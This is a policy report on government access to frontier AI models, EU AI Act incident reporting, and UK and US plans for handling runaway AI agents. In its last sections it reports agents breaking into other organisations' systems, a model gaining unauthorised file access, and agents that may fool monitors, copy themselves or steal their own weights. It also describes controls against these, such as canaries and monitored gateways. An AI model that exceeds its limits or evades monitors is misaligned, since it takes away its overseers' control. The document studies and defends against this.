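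The EU had waited 156 days from the first announcement. The AI Office's new powers may have helped a little at the end, since they took effect five weeks before ENISA got access. But the Commission credited "constructive engagement", and there is no sign that it made a formal demand. Under Article 92, the Commission could have ordered Anthropic to turn off its logging instead of bargaining over what the company could see.

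Article 92 covers evaluations of the model, but ENISA may use Mythos only for defence. ENISA can search the software of a European waterworks for flaws, and it can pass on what it learns, since it supports the Commission's cybersecurity unit. The AI Office also needs to know whether Mythos would break out of its limits, but ENISA's agreement probably doesn't cover tests of that. An EU official admitted to AFP that the same access problem could arise again.

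### How Washington blocked British tests

The UK AISI's access proved less secure than it had looked in April. Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time when it launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and credited its "trusted relationships" with companies for its access to a range of models.

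Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

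A government that wants to repair its own systems first has a reason to delay sharing a strong hacking model with its allies, but they have systems to repair too. In the same week, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website.

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing The Telegraph, reported that the White House had reversed its policy after he lobbied against it. Narayan did not list all the models, so it was unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on foreign technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any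 outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

### The international network

A government without access to models could manage better if others shared their findings. The institutes have had an international network since November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The AI Office represents the EU. France also has its own seat, while the other 26 member states depend on the AI Office. China and India have institutes but are not members.

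The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name reflected an emphasis on developing test methods together, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

Since then, the network has worked on evaluation, as its name suggests. At a meeting in San Diego that month, members discussed how to run automated tests (NIST, 2026). In 2026 they met in Seoul to discuss the science of evaluation. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), published that July, stresses the role of outside evaluators.

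Shared methods help governments compare results. For example, the UK AISI let Mythos use up to 100 million tokens in each simulated attack, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. If another government's institute ran the same test with 10 million tokens, it could report much weaker performance, and officials might think the two institutes disagreed about the danger.

The network does not seem to share warnings. Its published work describes no urgent channel between members and no duty to tell the others about a dangerous finding. Members can still call one another or publish their findings, as Britain did in April, but they decide case by case whether to do so.

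A channel for warnings would be harder to build than a common test method. Ten governments would have to keep an unrepaired flaw secret, and companies might share less with the UK AISI if it passed their models' weaknesses straight to nine other countries. Experts who test models for the AI Office must also protect business secrets, although the Office could probably share a conclusion without the details, such as that a certain model can carry out an attack on a waterworks. The members also have different interests. In February NIST wrote that the American centre would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

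### Trust and legal power

Supporters of voluntary access can point to April 2026, when the UK AISI published its results before the EU had arranged a meeting. A company that trusts its testers can show them an unfinished model and fix the problems they find before release. A regulator may find it harder to get such early access, because a company has reason to be careful about what it shows a body that can fine it.

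In April, the AI Office could not yet compel anyone to provide access, so the EU was also asking for voluntary access, and it had a weaker relationship with Anthropic. The events of April are therefore not a fair comparison between access based on trust and access required by law.

The events of September, however, suggest that a government can lose access when it most needs it. If criminals had attacked British hospitals with Mythos 5.1 that month, the institute would have had to rely on Anthropic's description of the model, as EU officials did in April. De Zoete's good relations with the company could not prevent the loss of access, because the White House had requested it. But the institute kept access to some leading models, and ministers announced the reversal six weeks after Mythos 5.1 launched.

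A British law like the AI Act might not have helped much. If the US government forbids a company to share a model abroad, a foreign fine only forces the company to choose between breaking American law and leaving the foreign market. The EU official who spoke to AFP also admitted that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms, because Europe depends on their technology.

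Legal power is most useful when a model is already on sale in Europe and its developer won't cooperate. A developer could easily refuse in an emergency, when it may fear that tests will produce evidence against it. The AI Office can then insist on access, while the UK AISI can only ask. The EU can also seek early access through agreements and keep Article 92 in reserve. Britain has no similar power to fall back on. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that Britain's October plans contained "no obligation on AI developers".

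Britain and the EU need the US government's goodwill to get access to a model that its developer keeps inside the United States. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's negotiator on the AI Act, wants Europe to build its own chips, cloud computing and a publicly funded AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics centre near Geneva. That would take years, so for now British and EU emergency planners have to prepare for attacks that use models their own governments have never tested.

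## How reports of AI incidents reach the authorities

Officials use incident reports to learn what AI models have already done, in addition to testing what they could do. The EU's AI Act has two channels for these reports. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report to the AI Office under Article 55(1)(c). Companies that provide *high-risk AI systems* report to national authorities under Article 73. High-risk systems are those the Act regulates strictly because of their uses, such as choosing job applicants, keeping a power grid safe or deciding which patient a doctor sees first.

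### The two channels

Under Article 55(1)(c), a developer must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible fixes, "without undue delay". The report goes to the AI Office "and, as appropriate, to national competent authorities", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Article 55(1)(c) doesn't specify when a report to national authorities is appropriate, so the developer initially decides whether to send them one. The National Law Review pointed out that the Digital Omnibus did not postpone this duty.

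The European Commission's *Article 73*, which shows the text as amended in July 2026, requires a provider to report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where the harm happened. The provider must report as soon as it finds a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or for a *widespread infringement*, which is a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. A provider that doesn't know everything yet can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

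The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also notify the Commission immediately, even if it decides to do nothing.

### Whether the Digital Omnibus delays Article 73

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III, so on paper it does not delay Article 73, which is in Chapter IX. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* accordingly gives the article's starting date as 2 August 2026.

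The delay is more than a year in practice. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III, haven't started to apply. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. Until then no system is legally high-risk, so nobody has to report under Article 73. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, reached the same conclusion in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which gives those two dates for the reporting duty itself. A regulator could argue that a system which plainly fits Annex III is already high-risk, but the company could reply, probably successfully, that the article which gives Annex III its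 effect doesn't apply yet.

If a company puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules apply only if somebody significantly changes its design afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private clinic could therefore keep using an unchanged system from 2026 for many years without anyone having to report the system's failures under Article 73.

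The Commission's guidance on Article 73 is also late. The law required it by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft on 26 September, with comments open until 7 November. Latvijas Banka still listed it as a draft after the Omnibus had taken effect, and the Commission does not seem to have adopted a final version since. Several of the draft's lists end in an ellipsis where more examples should go, and the part on the Commission's own role is a single line about informing other authorities and an alert system. No company has to use the guidance for another year, so the delay has done little harm so far.

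### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

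The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* explains how bad each harm has to be. An injury or illness is serious if, for example, it threatens someone's life or puts them in hospital. A breach of fundamental rights has to be significant and on a large scale, as when a recruitment program rejects applicants because of their ethnicity.

The word "irreversible" excludes many emergencies. In the earlier example, a gang stopped a water company's pumps and left 200,000 people without water. If engineers restarted the pumps two days later, the disruption would be serious but not irreversible. Under the draft, a disruption is irreversible if, for instance, physical infrastructure has to be rebuilt, the water is contaminated, or essential records are permanently lost. The attack would still be reportable if the lack of water put someone in hospital. If the provider can't tell within two days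 whether the damage is permanent, it should still send an initial report. But emergency planners need to know about an outage of this size even when it is reversible.

Under the draft's causation test, an AI system's failure caused a harm if the harm probably would not have happened without it. The cause can be indirect, as when an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor who relies on the result gives the patient the wrong treatment. The test covers both the system's intended use and any misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, but not unexpected errors by users.

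This test works better for a misread scan than for a crime. In the earlier ransomware example, an AI model raised the gangs' success rate from 0.5% to 2%. One in four successful attacks would have succeeded without the model, so there is a 75% chance that any particular one needed its help. If the model had raised the rate only to 0.8%, five in eight would have succeeded anyway, and the chance would be 37.5%. A test that requires more than 50% would then let the provider leave out every attack, even though the model had caused three in eight of them.

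The draft covers only high-risk systems. The definition in Article 3(49) also mentions only AI systems, while Article 55(1)(c) applies to models, so model developers need another text to learn what they must report.

### The Code's deadlines and the template

Most developers use the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) for incident reporting. Commitment 9 defines "without undue delay" as specific deadlines in days, which largely match those in Article 73 of the EU AI Act.

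| Harm | Article 73 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Code of Practice (now) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
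| Breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

The deadlines under Article 73 and the Code are similar, but they start at different moments. Article 73's deadlines run from when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident, while the Code's run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. For example, a developer might read about a death at a hospital in the news and learn only weeks later that the hospital's software ran on its model.

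The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but Article 3(49) does not list such breaches among its four harms. The Code's examples are cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, including by the model itself, which need not kill anyone or cause permanent damage. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation, so a developer could argue that a break-in that causes none of the four harms is not a serious incident. This became a practical question in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into other companies' computers.

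A developer's first report must cover the first seven of these points, as far as it knows them:

1. when the incident began and ended
2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events
4. which model was involved
5. what evidence exists of the model's part in it
6. what the developer has done or plans to do
7. what it recommends that the authorities do
8. the root cause, including what people typed into the model and which safeguards failed
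9. related patterns that the developer has noticed since release, such as a series of near misses

The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a full report within 60 days of resolving it. The Code allows later reports in exceptional circumstances. The developer must keep its records for at least five years. Meta has not signed the Code, so its only deadline is the Act's "without undue delay".

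On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports, with fields that follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Commission wanted reports to be consistent and transparent (MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025)). The form has no field for whether a report is the first, an update or the last, as act legal noticed. This is easy to fix, but it could confuse an official who receives several versions of the same report within a week.

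The seventh point is probably the most valuable to responders, because the developer may know that switching off one feature would stop the harm. The list also omits who else uses the model. This is a larger gap than the missing field, because officials would need that information to warn other hospitals.

Near misses appear only in the ninth point, as background to an incident that did happen. If a model helped a gang reach a waterworks' pump controls and an engineer disconnected the controls in time, the ninth point would not require the developer to report it.

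Signatories have some reason to report honestly. The recitals in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* explain that the Act's confidentiality rules cover information companies send to the AI Office, and the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the AI Office can also fine signatories, and act legal thought it remained to be seen whether that principle would hold in practice.

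### A hospital system fails in two countries

This hypothetical case is set in January 2028. An American developer, whose European company is in Dublin, has signed the Code and offers a general-purpose model with systemic risk. An unrelated Dutch software company has used that model to build a program that sorts emergency patients by urgency, one of the high-risk uses in Annex III. The program went on sale in mid-December 2027, and hospitals in Vienna and Turin use it. This example assumes for now that the program isn't legally a medical device.

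On 10 January the developer updates its model, and the program starts to rank some patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as low priority. On 11 January a patient in Vienna dies after a six-hour wait, and the hospital suspects the program the next day. In Turin a patient goes into intensive care. On 12 January the program there crashes and the hospital has to turn ambulances away overnight. Staff connect the patient's condition with the program on 13 January.

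The Dutch company first looks for a mistake in its own software. On 31 January it finds that the new version of the model caused the problem, and tells the developer.

The Turin hospital also has to report the crash under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for essential services. NIS2 reports go to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which handles cyberattacks, or to another cybersecurity authority.

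| Who reports | What | To whom | Latest date | Would the duty apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turin hospital | The crash, under NIS2 | Italian CSIRT | Early warning 13 January, notification 15 January, final report a month later | Yes |
| Both hospitals | Their suspicions about the program | Dutch company, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities | 13 January (Vienna), 14 January (Turin) | No |
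| Dutch company | The death | Austrian market surveillance authority | 22 January | No |
| Dutch company | The patient in intensive care | Italian market surveillance authority | 28 January | No |
| Austrian and Italian authorities | Both incidents | European Commission | Immediately after they learn of them | No |
| Developer | Both incidents, in one initial report | AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | 10 February | Yes |
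| Developer | Updates and a final report | The same | Every four weeks, then within 60 days after it resolves the incident | Yes |

The hospitals' deadlines come from the Commission's draft, which gives organisations that use a high-risk system 24 hours to tell its provider about an incident. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the hospital has to take over the provider's reporting duties.

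The developer could report 30 days after the death without breaking the Code. Reporting under Article 73 would be faster, because the Austrian authority would hear by 22 January and tell the Commission at once. In December 2026, however, only reporting under the Code is available. The Dutch company would have no duty to tell Austria, which had not named a market surveillance authority by November anyway. Which authorities learned of the incident, and when, would depend on how soon the Dutch company found the fault and warned the developer, and on whether the developer considered it appropriate to inform the Austrian and Italian authorities as well as the AI Office.

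The 2028 dates could also be much earlier. The program has harmed patients in two member states other than the provider's own, so the case might be a widespread infringement. The Dutch company would then have two days to report, making the deadlines 14 January for Vienna and 15 January for Turin. To know whether the two-day limit applied, its lawyers would have to decide within that time whether somebody had broken an EU law protecting individuals and harmed a collective interest such as public health. Reporting early would be sensible, since an incomplete report is allowed.

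If the program were a medical device, as much diagnostic software is, Article 73 would require a report only for breaches of fundamental rights. Reports of the death would go to the medical device authorities under separate law. Those authorities know hospitals well, but they may not realise that another company's program in a different country runs on the same model.

If the American developer had built the program itself, its Article 73 reports would go to the AI Office instead of to Austria and Italy. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists receiving such reports among the Office's new tasks. The Office would then receive reports about both the model and the program, and could connect them much sooner.

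Both companies will want to repair the fault quickly, and this could destroy evidence. Article 73 forbids the Dutch company from altering the program in a way that could affect the investigation until it has informed the authorities. A telephone call would be enough, so the rule needn't delay a repair that protects patients. But the rule binds only the provider of the system, so the developer could replace the faulty model overnight, and investigators might never be able to test the version that ranked the patients. The Code reduces this risk by requiring developers to keep relevant records before anything goes wrong.

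### Who else hears about an incident

As in the earlier Belgian example, when the AI Office supervises a high-risk system, it must pass on a report about that system only to the provider's home country, which is often Ireland. Neither Article 55(1)(c) nor Commitment 9 requires the Office to forward a report about a model to anyone.

The Office may appoint experts and auditors to help it monitor systems. Under a narrower rule, it must share what it learns from their work with the relevant national authorities.

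Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, national authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident. They must also inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights when an incident concerns those rights. The article has no similar rule for civil protection agencies, health ministries or other emergency planners, though an official may well contact them anyway.

Planners get faster reports under cybersecurity law. NIS2 requires a first warning within 24 hours, and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which protects essential services against all kinds of disruption, sets the same limit. However, these reports come from operators such as hospitals and waterworks, whose staff may not know which AI model their software uses. The reports go to cybersecurity and resilience authorities, not to the AI Office.

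The Commission's draft would rely on these laws even more heavily for infrastructure. If the provider of an Annex III system already has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The draft applies this exception to AI for road traffic, water, gas, heating, electricity and digital infrastructure because those sectors come under NIS2 and the resilience directive. But the exception depends on the provider's duties. A waterworks must report under NIS2, while the software company that sold it an AI safety control may have no such duty. If the Commission keeps this wording, an AI failure that wrecked the pumps might not be reported under Article 73, and the two-day deadline for critical infrastructure would rarely apply to the AI systems that protect it. A few pages earlier, the draft treats some NIS2 incidents as serious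 incidents under the AI Act, so the final version needs to settle which rule applies.

If every report went to everyone, secrets could leak and companies might write less, the same problems a warning channel between the institutes would raise. But the hospital case shows that a useful warning needs little detail. The AI Office could tell every member state which model was faulty, when the developer had updated it, what kind of mistake it was making and how to go back to the older version. A hospital in Porto with a different program could act on that, and the warning would reveal no trade secrets.

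### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Both EU channels mainly cover incidents that have already caused harm. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposed an American law that would require reports sooner. Before releasing a leading AI system, a developer would write a *national security case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency immediately, within 24 hours at most.

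Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot can't help a programmer with no hacking experience to attack a waterworks. A university researcher then gets the chatbot to plan such an attack on a mock network. No real water supply is disrupted, so the event isn't a serious incident under Article 3(49). It would be reportable the next day under Ortega's rule, because the developer's claim is no longer safe to rely on.

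The agency could then coordinate emergency measures to limit the harm and investigate with extensive access to the system. After a failure at one company, it could also require every relevant developer to strengthen its safeguards, which would protect the other companies' customers. Ortega took these powers from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. He argues that the reporting rules in these fields are good models because a disaster in any of them could kill thousands of people in a short time, and AI may soon pose a similar risk. Those rules also cover near misses or early signs of harm.

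The comparison with nuclear power is weaker in one respect, because a power station has a limited number of staff and well-understood warning signs, while millions of people try new things on a chatbot every day. If every successful attempt to trick a chatbot counted as weakening a claim in the developer's national security case, the agency might receive hundreds of reports a week and miss the important one. Developers also write the claims themselves, so a company that promised little would have little to report. The agency would therefore need to review each case before release and reject vague ones.

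Ortega's proposal covers only systems that are already public, although he notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use. Its basic version would not have covered OpenAI's 2026 agent incidents, which happened during testing. Nor would the proposal cover what happened to the patients in Vienna and Turin, since a faulty triage program is not a threat to national security. It could therefore add to the EU's rules but not replace them.

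Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine American fields, including aviation, medicines, dams and pesticides. They identified seven choices that the designers of any such system have to make:

- whether it should help people learn from mistakes or hold companies to account
- who sends and receives the reports
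- whether they concern safety, rights or security
- whether to include hazards and near misses as well as actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory
- who may know the reporter's identity
- what happens after a report arrives

Whether a reporting system is meant for learning or accountability affects most other choices about its design. Wei and Heim found that few systems manage both, because people are reluctant to volunteer their mistakes to an authority that can fine them. The AI Office has that power. Compulsory reporting works well for events the company can't easily hide, such as a death in a hospital, but less well for near misses, which only the company may know about.

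Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two purposes. American aviation has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, flight attendants and air traffic controllers. Collecting reports from a wider range of people also makes the records more complete. Researchers estimated that the authorities had records of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%.

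In the hospital case, a nurse in Vienna would probably notice the strange rankings before either company did. Under the Code, developers must tell users and other companies about any direct channels for reporting problems, but the nurse may not know which developer to contact. A simple form for hospital staff, with fields for the program's name and a description of the mistake, could have connected Vienna with Turin by 13 January.

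Europe could combine these ideas. The AI Office could keep requiring reports of actual harm and add Ortega's 24-hour rule for the few safety claims whose failure could kill many people. A body without the power to fine, such as France's INESIA, could collect voluntary reports of less serious near misses. Companies would use that channel only if the AI Office promised not to punish them for what they reported through it, and the Office would have to decide in advance which discoveries were too dangerous for that promise to cover.

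## Who advises on incident response in the United Kingdom and the United States

Britain and the United States have no AI regulator like the AI Office. In both countries, the people who notice an AI incident, the people who understand the model and the people who can give orders usually work for different organisations. Britain is extending its defences against cyberattacks, which rely on victims to report attacks, to cover AI. The American government has published more detailed advice about runaway agents, but it is voluntary and leaves most decisions to developers.

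### An attack on a British ministry

On 27 November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British pensions and benefits, announced disruption to its online services and later confirmed a cyberattack. Pension and benefit payments continued. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reported that the department was working with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre to investigate and restore services. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the government had prepared for such an attack and followed a "well-rehearsed plan", according to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026).

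Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and told the department to commission an expert review. He also asked the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, to rapidly assess cyber defences across government. The department therefore seems to have run the recovery with advice from cyber specialists, while the prime minister dealt with the wider consequences.

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote to Burnham that weekend about the direction of AI in general. It told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. It also believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day, as LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported. The institute can evidently get a warning to the prime minister quickly, but this one did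 not help restore the department's computers.

The NCSC was the obvious adviser on the attack itself. The speed and nature of the attackers' activity led Burnham to think that they had used AI tools, but investigators had not finished their work. The NCSC said that recent AI-assisted attacks in general exploited known weaknesses and that AI had made them faster, cheaper and more persistent. Responders can handle such an attack much like any other, by fixing the weakness, removing the intruder and checking what is missing. They need the institute more when an AI agent is acting on its own, because somebody has to work out what it may do next and whether its developer can stop it.

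Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The institute's threat models could help officials write scenarios for the National Risk Register, the government's published list of the emergencies it prepares for. In the worst emergencies, ministers and officials meet in COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. A COBR meeting about a runaway agent would need someone with the institute's knowledge from the start.

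### The October plan for runaway agents

Six weeks before the attack, the government had promised to prepare for agents that act beyond their instructions, after a series of incidents in which agents broke into other organisations' computers. *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October (Narayan, 2026), announced a "specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving agentic AI". According to Infosecurity Magazine, the AI minister said in a speech that day that the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), the NCSC and the UK AISI would develop it, working together on ways to respond to such incidents and contain them.

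The UK AISI knows how agents get around their limits, the NCSC knows how to help an organisation under attack, and the department can change the rules. But they may disagree in an emergency. If an agent broke into a water company, the NCSC might want to cut it off at once, while the AISI might want to watch it for ten more minutes to see whether it had copied itself elsewhere. The plan needs to specify who makes that decision. Infosecurity Magazine noted that the government was still working out many of the details.

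Other parts of the plan are further along. Two pilot schemes had already used advanced AI to find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems. The government's monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight. Faster fixes may prevent more harm than the response plan, since the NCSC says AI-assisted attackers are exploiting old weaknesses. A National Cyber Action Plan was due in the week of 7 December, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

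Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the October announcement created no new regulatory power, set no timetable and put no duty on AI developers. She told ITPro that the government had promised only to "consider", "explore" or "look at" its main proposals. She added that even a duty to report incidents might apply only to the victims. Her description fits the written statement, in which the government said it would "consider" how a bill already before Parliament could better protect essential services. A week later, however, the government proposed an addition to that bill.

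### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The bill would update Britain's 2018 cybersecurity rules for services such as energy, transport, water and health, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. It is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the House of Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

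Under the bill, an organisation would have to notify its regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident and send them a fuller report within 72 hours. The duty would also cover some near misses, because it includes significant incidents that compromise a system's security without interrupting the service. For example, a water company might have to report that a gang got into its office network, even if the gang never reached the pumps.

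As introduced in November 2025, the bill would also let a minister instruct regulators, and the organisations they supervise, to take specific measures against a cyber threat to national security. Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) gives closer monitoring and the separation of high-risk networks as examples. A minister could order a water company to disconnect its pumps from its office network, which would protect the pumps from a criminal or an AI agent in that network.

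The UK government proposed a clause on AI on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause would help officials find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and detailed regulations and a consultation will follow. Commentators disagree about how much the clause would do.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that the bill would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and punish those that refuse. If an energy company used a foreign model, the bill could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier. Smith feared that such powers would slow Britain's access to new models, and cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11%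 in the EU, compared with the United States. This is a real drawback, especially for people who need the newest models to repair software, but it is small enough that better incident reports might be worth it.

Miller, in *Cyber security*, thought that the bill barely addressed the problem. He wrote that the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, but a company can't lose oversight it never had. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller also described how defences at his own company, HelmGuard, stopped an agent that tried to fetch secrets from live systems. Under the bill, he wrote, a company would report such a near miss voluntarily, if at all. However, Narayan had included near misses in his plans for the bill on 12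 October.

Smith and Miller could both be right, because she was describing how ministers might use the clause and he was describing what companies would have to do without being asked. Much of this will depend on the detailed regulations. Polo's objection is now partly out of date, since the clause contains a new power. But the bill's reporting duties still fall mainly on the organisations that are attacked, unless regulators treat AI developers as critical suppliers.

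Lord Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, sought three amendments on statutory powers for the UK AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Such powers could reduce the institute's reliance on developers' goodwill. Receiving incident reports directly would also help. Reports go to regulators and the NCSC, so someone at the NCSC has to recognise that an attack looks like the work of an AI agent and call the institute.

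Another member, Lord Birt, proposed replacing the various cyber regulators with a single Office for Cyber Resilience. The government rejected the idea. A single regulator would more easily notice that the same agent had broken into a hospital and a data centre, but the NCSC can already do this if it receives every report and has time to read them. Lord Birt also objected to the bill covering only 12 infrastructure sectors. This complaint is harder to answer, because an agent could break into many British companies that have no duty to tell the NCSC.

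The government also plans to restrict information sharing abroad to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. That would protect details of British weaknesses, but four members of the international network of AI institutes (Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea) are outside those groups, so Britain might be unable to send them a useful warning based on a report.

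### Whether ministers should be able to switch AI off

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed extending the bill to let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Data centres would have to install equipment for this and hold regular emergency exercises. They could challenge a shutdown in the High Court, and could reopen only after reducing the risk and starting to monitor for incidents. Eleven MPs and the campaign group Control AI supported the proposal, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

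Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. The government resisted it, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The government has a point, because Britain depends on foreign models and a British order wouldn't stop an agent on a server in Texas. Closing a data centre could also cut off banks and other customers who have nothing to do with the agent.

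The power would be most useful if an agent had copied itself to British servers, or if criminals were running a downloaded model there, because no developer could switch the model off remotely. The exercises might be worth running even without the power, because they would show how long a data centre takes to find and stop one customer's agent.

### What the Americans count as a control incident

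On 16 October, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving AI agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though companies that use finished agents can follow them too. The National Law Review called them the government's first effort to tell designers and users how to reduce the risks of such agents.

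A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's explicit or implicit limits. Implicit limits matter because no operator can list everything an agent mustn't do. If a water company asks an agent to cut costs and the agent sells the spare pumps, that is a control incident even if no written rule forbade the sale.

The agencies needed a term besides *cyber incident* because no computer comes under attack in that example. A control incident can also be an unauthorised payment, a message to an outsider or the movement of a machine. A control near miss stops short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

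Only actions an AI takes without instructions count as control incidents, so the attack on the British pensions ministry was not one if people directed the AI tools. The distinction helps investigators find the cause, but responders often can't apply it in the first hour, when they see only that something is moving through the network. They should isolate the affected computers in either case.

### The ten practices

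If an agent broke into a water company during a developer's test, the practices would cover the developer's work from before the test until after the repair.

| Stage | Practices | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1 and 2 | Give the agent only the access it needs, send its internet traffic through a monitored gateway, build a fast way to stop it, hold drills and assess the risks before the test |
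| Detect | 3 and 4 | Define the agent's limits, watch the model, its software, the computers and the network, and test whether the agent could fool the monitors |
| Respond | 5 and 6 | Stop the agent, pause similar ones, cancel any passwords it obtained and preserve the evidence |
| Recover | 7 | Rebuild from trusted copies and check that the repaired controls would have caught the agent |
| Report | 8, 9 and 10 | Tell the water company, the government and, where appropriate, the public |

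The practices assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in their restrictions. They therefore include several layers of protection, such as *canaries*, which are traps that raise an alarm when an agent gets somewhere it shouldn't. The developer should also prevent the agent from accessing the monitors and their logs. The agent's output might contain text designed to fool any AI model that checks it for trouble.

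Investigators should have people verify the key facts and should cross-check them with models from a different family than the agent's, since a related model might share the agent's faults. They should also check whether similar agents took part or escaped in the same way. To reconstruct events, they need the model's weights and records of its reasoning and of the actions that safeguards blocked. Keeping this material can conflict with privacy rules and a company's normal data-deletion schedule, so the National Law Review advised lawyers to resolve such conflicts before an incident.

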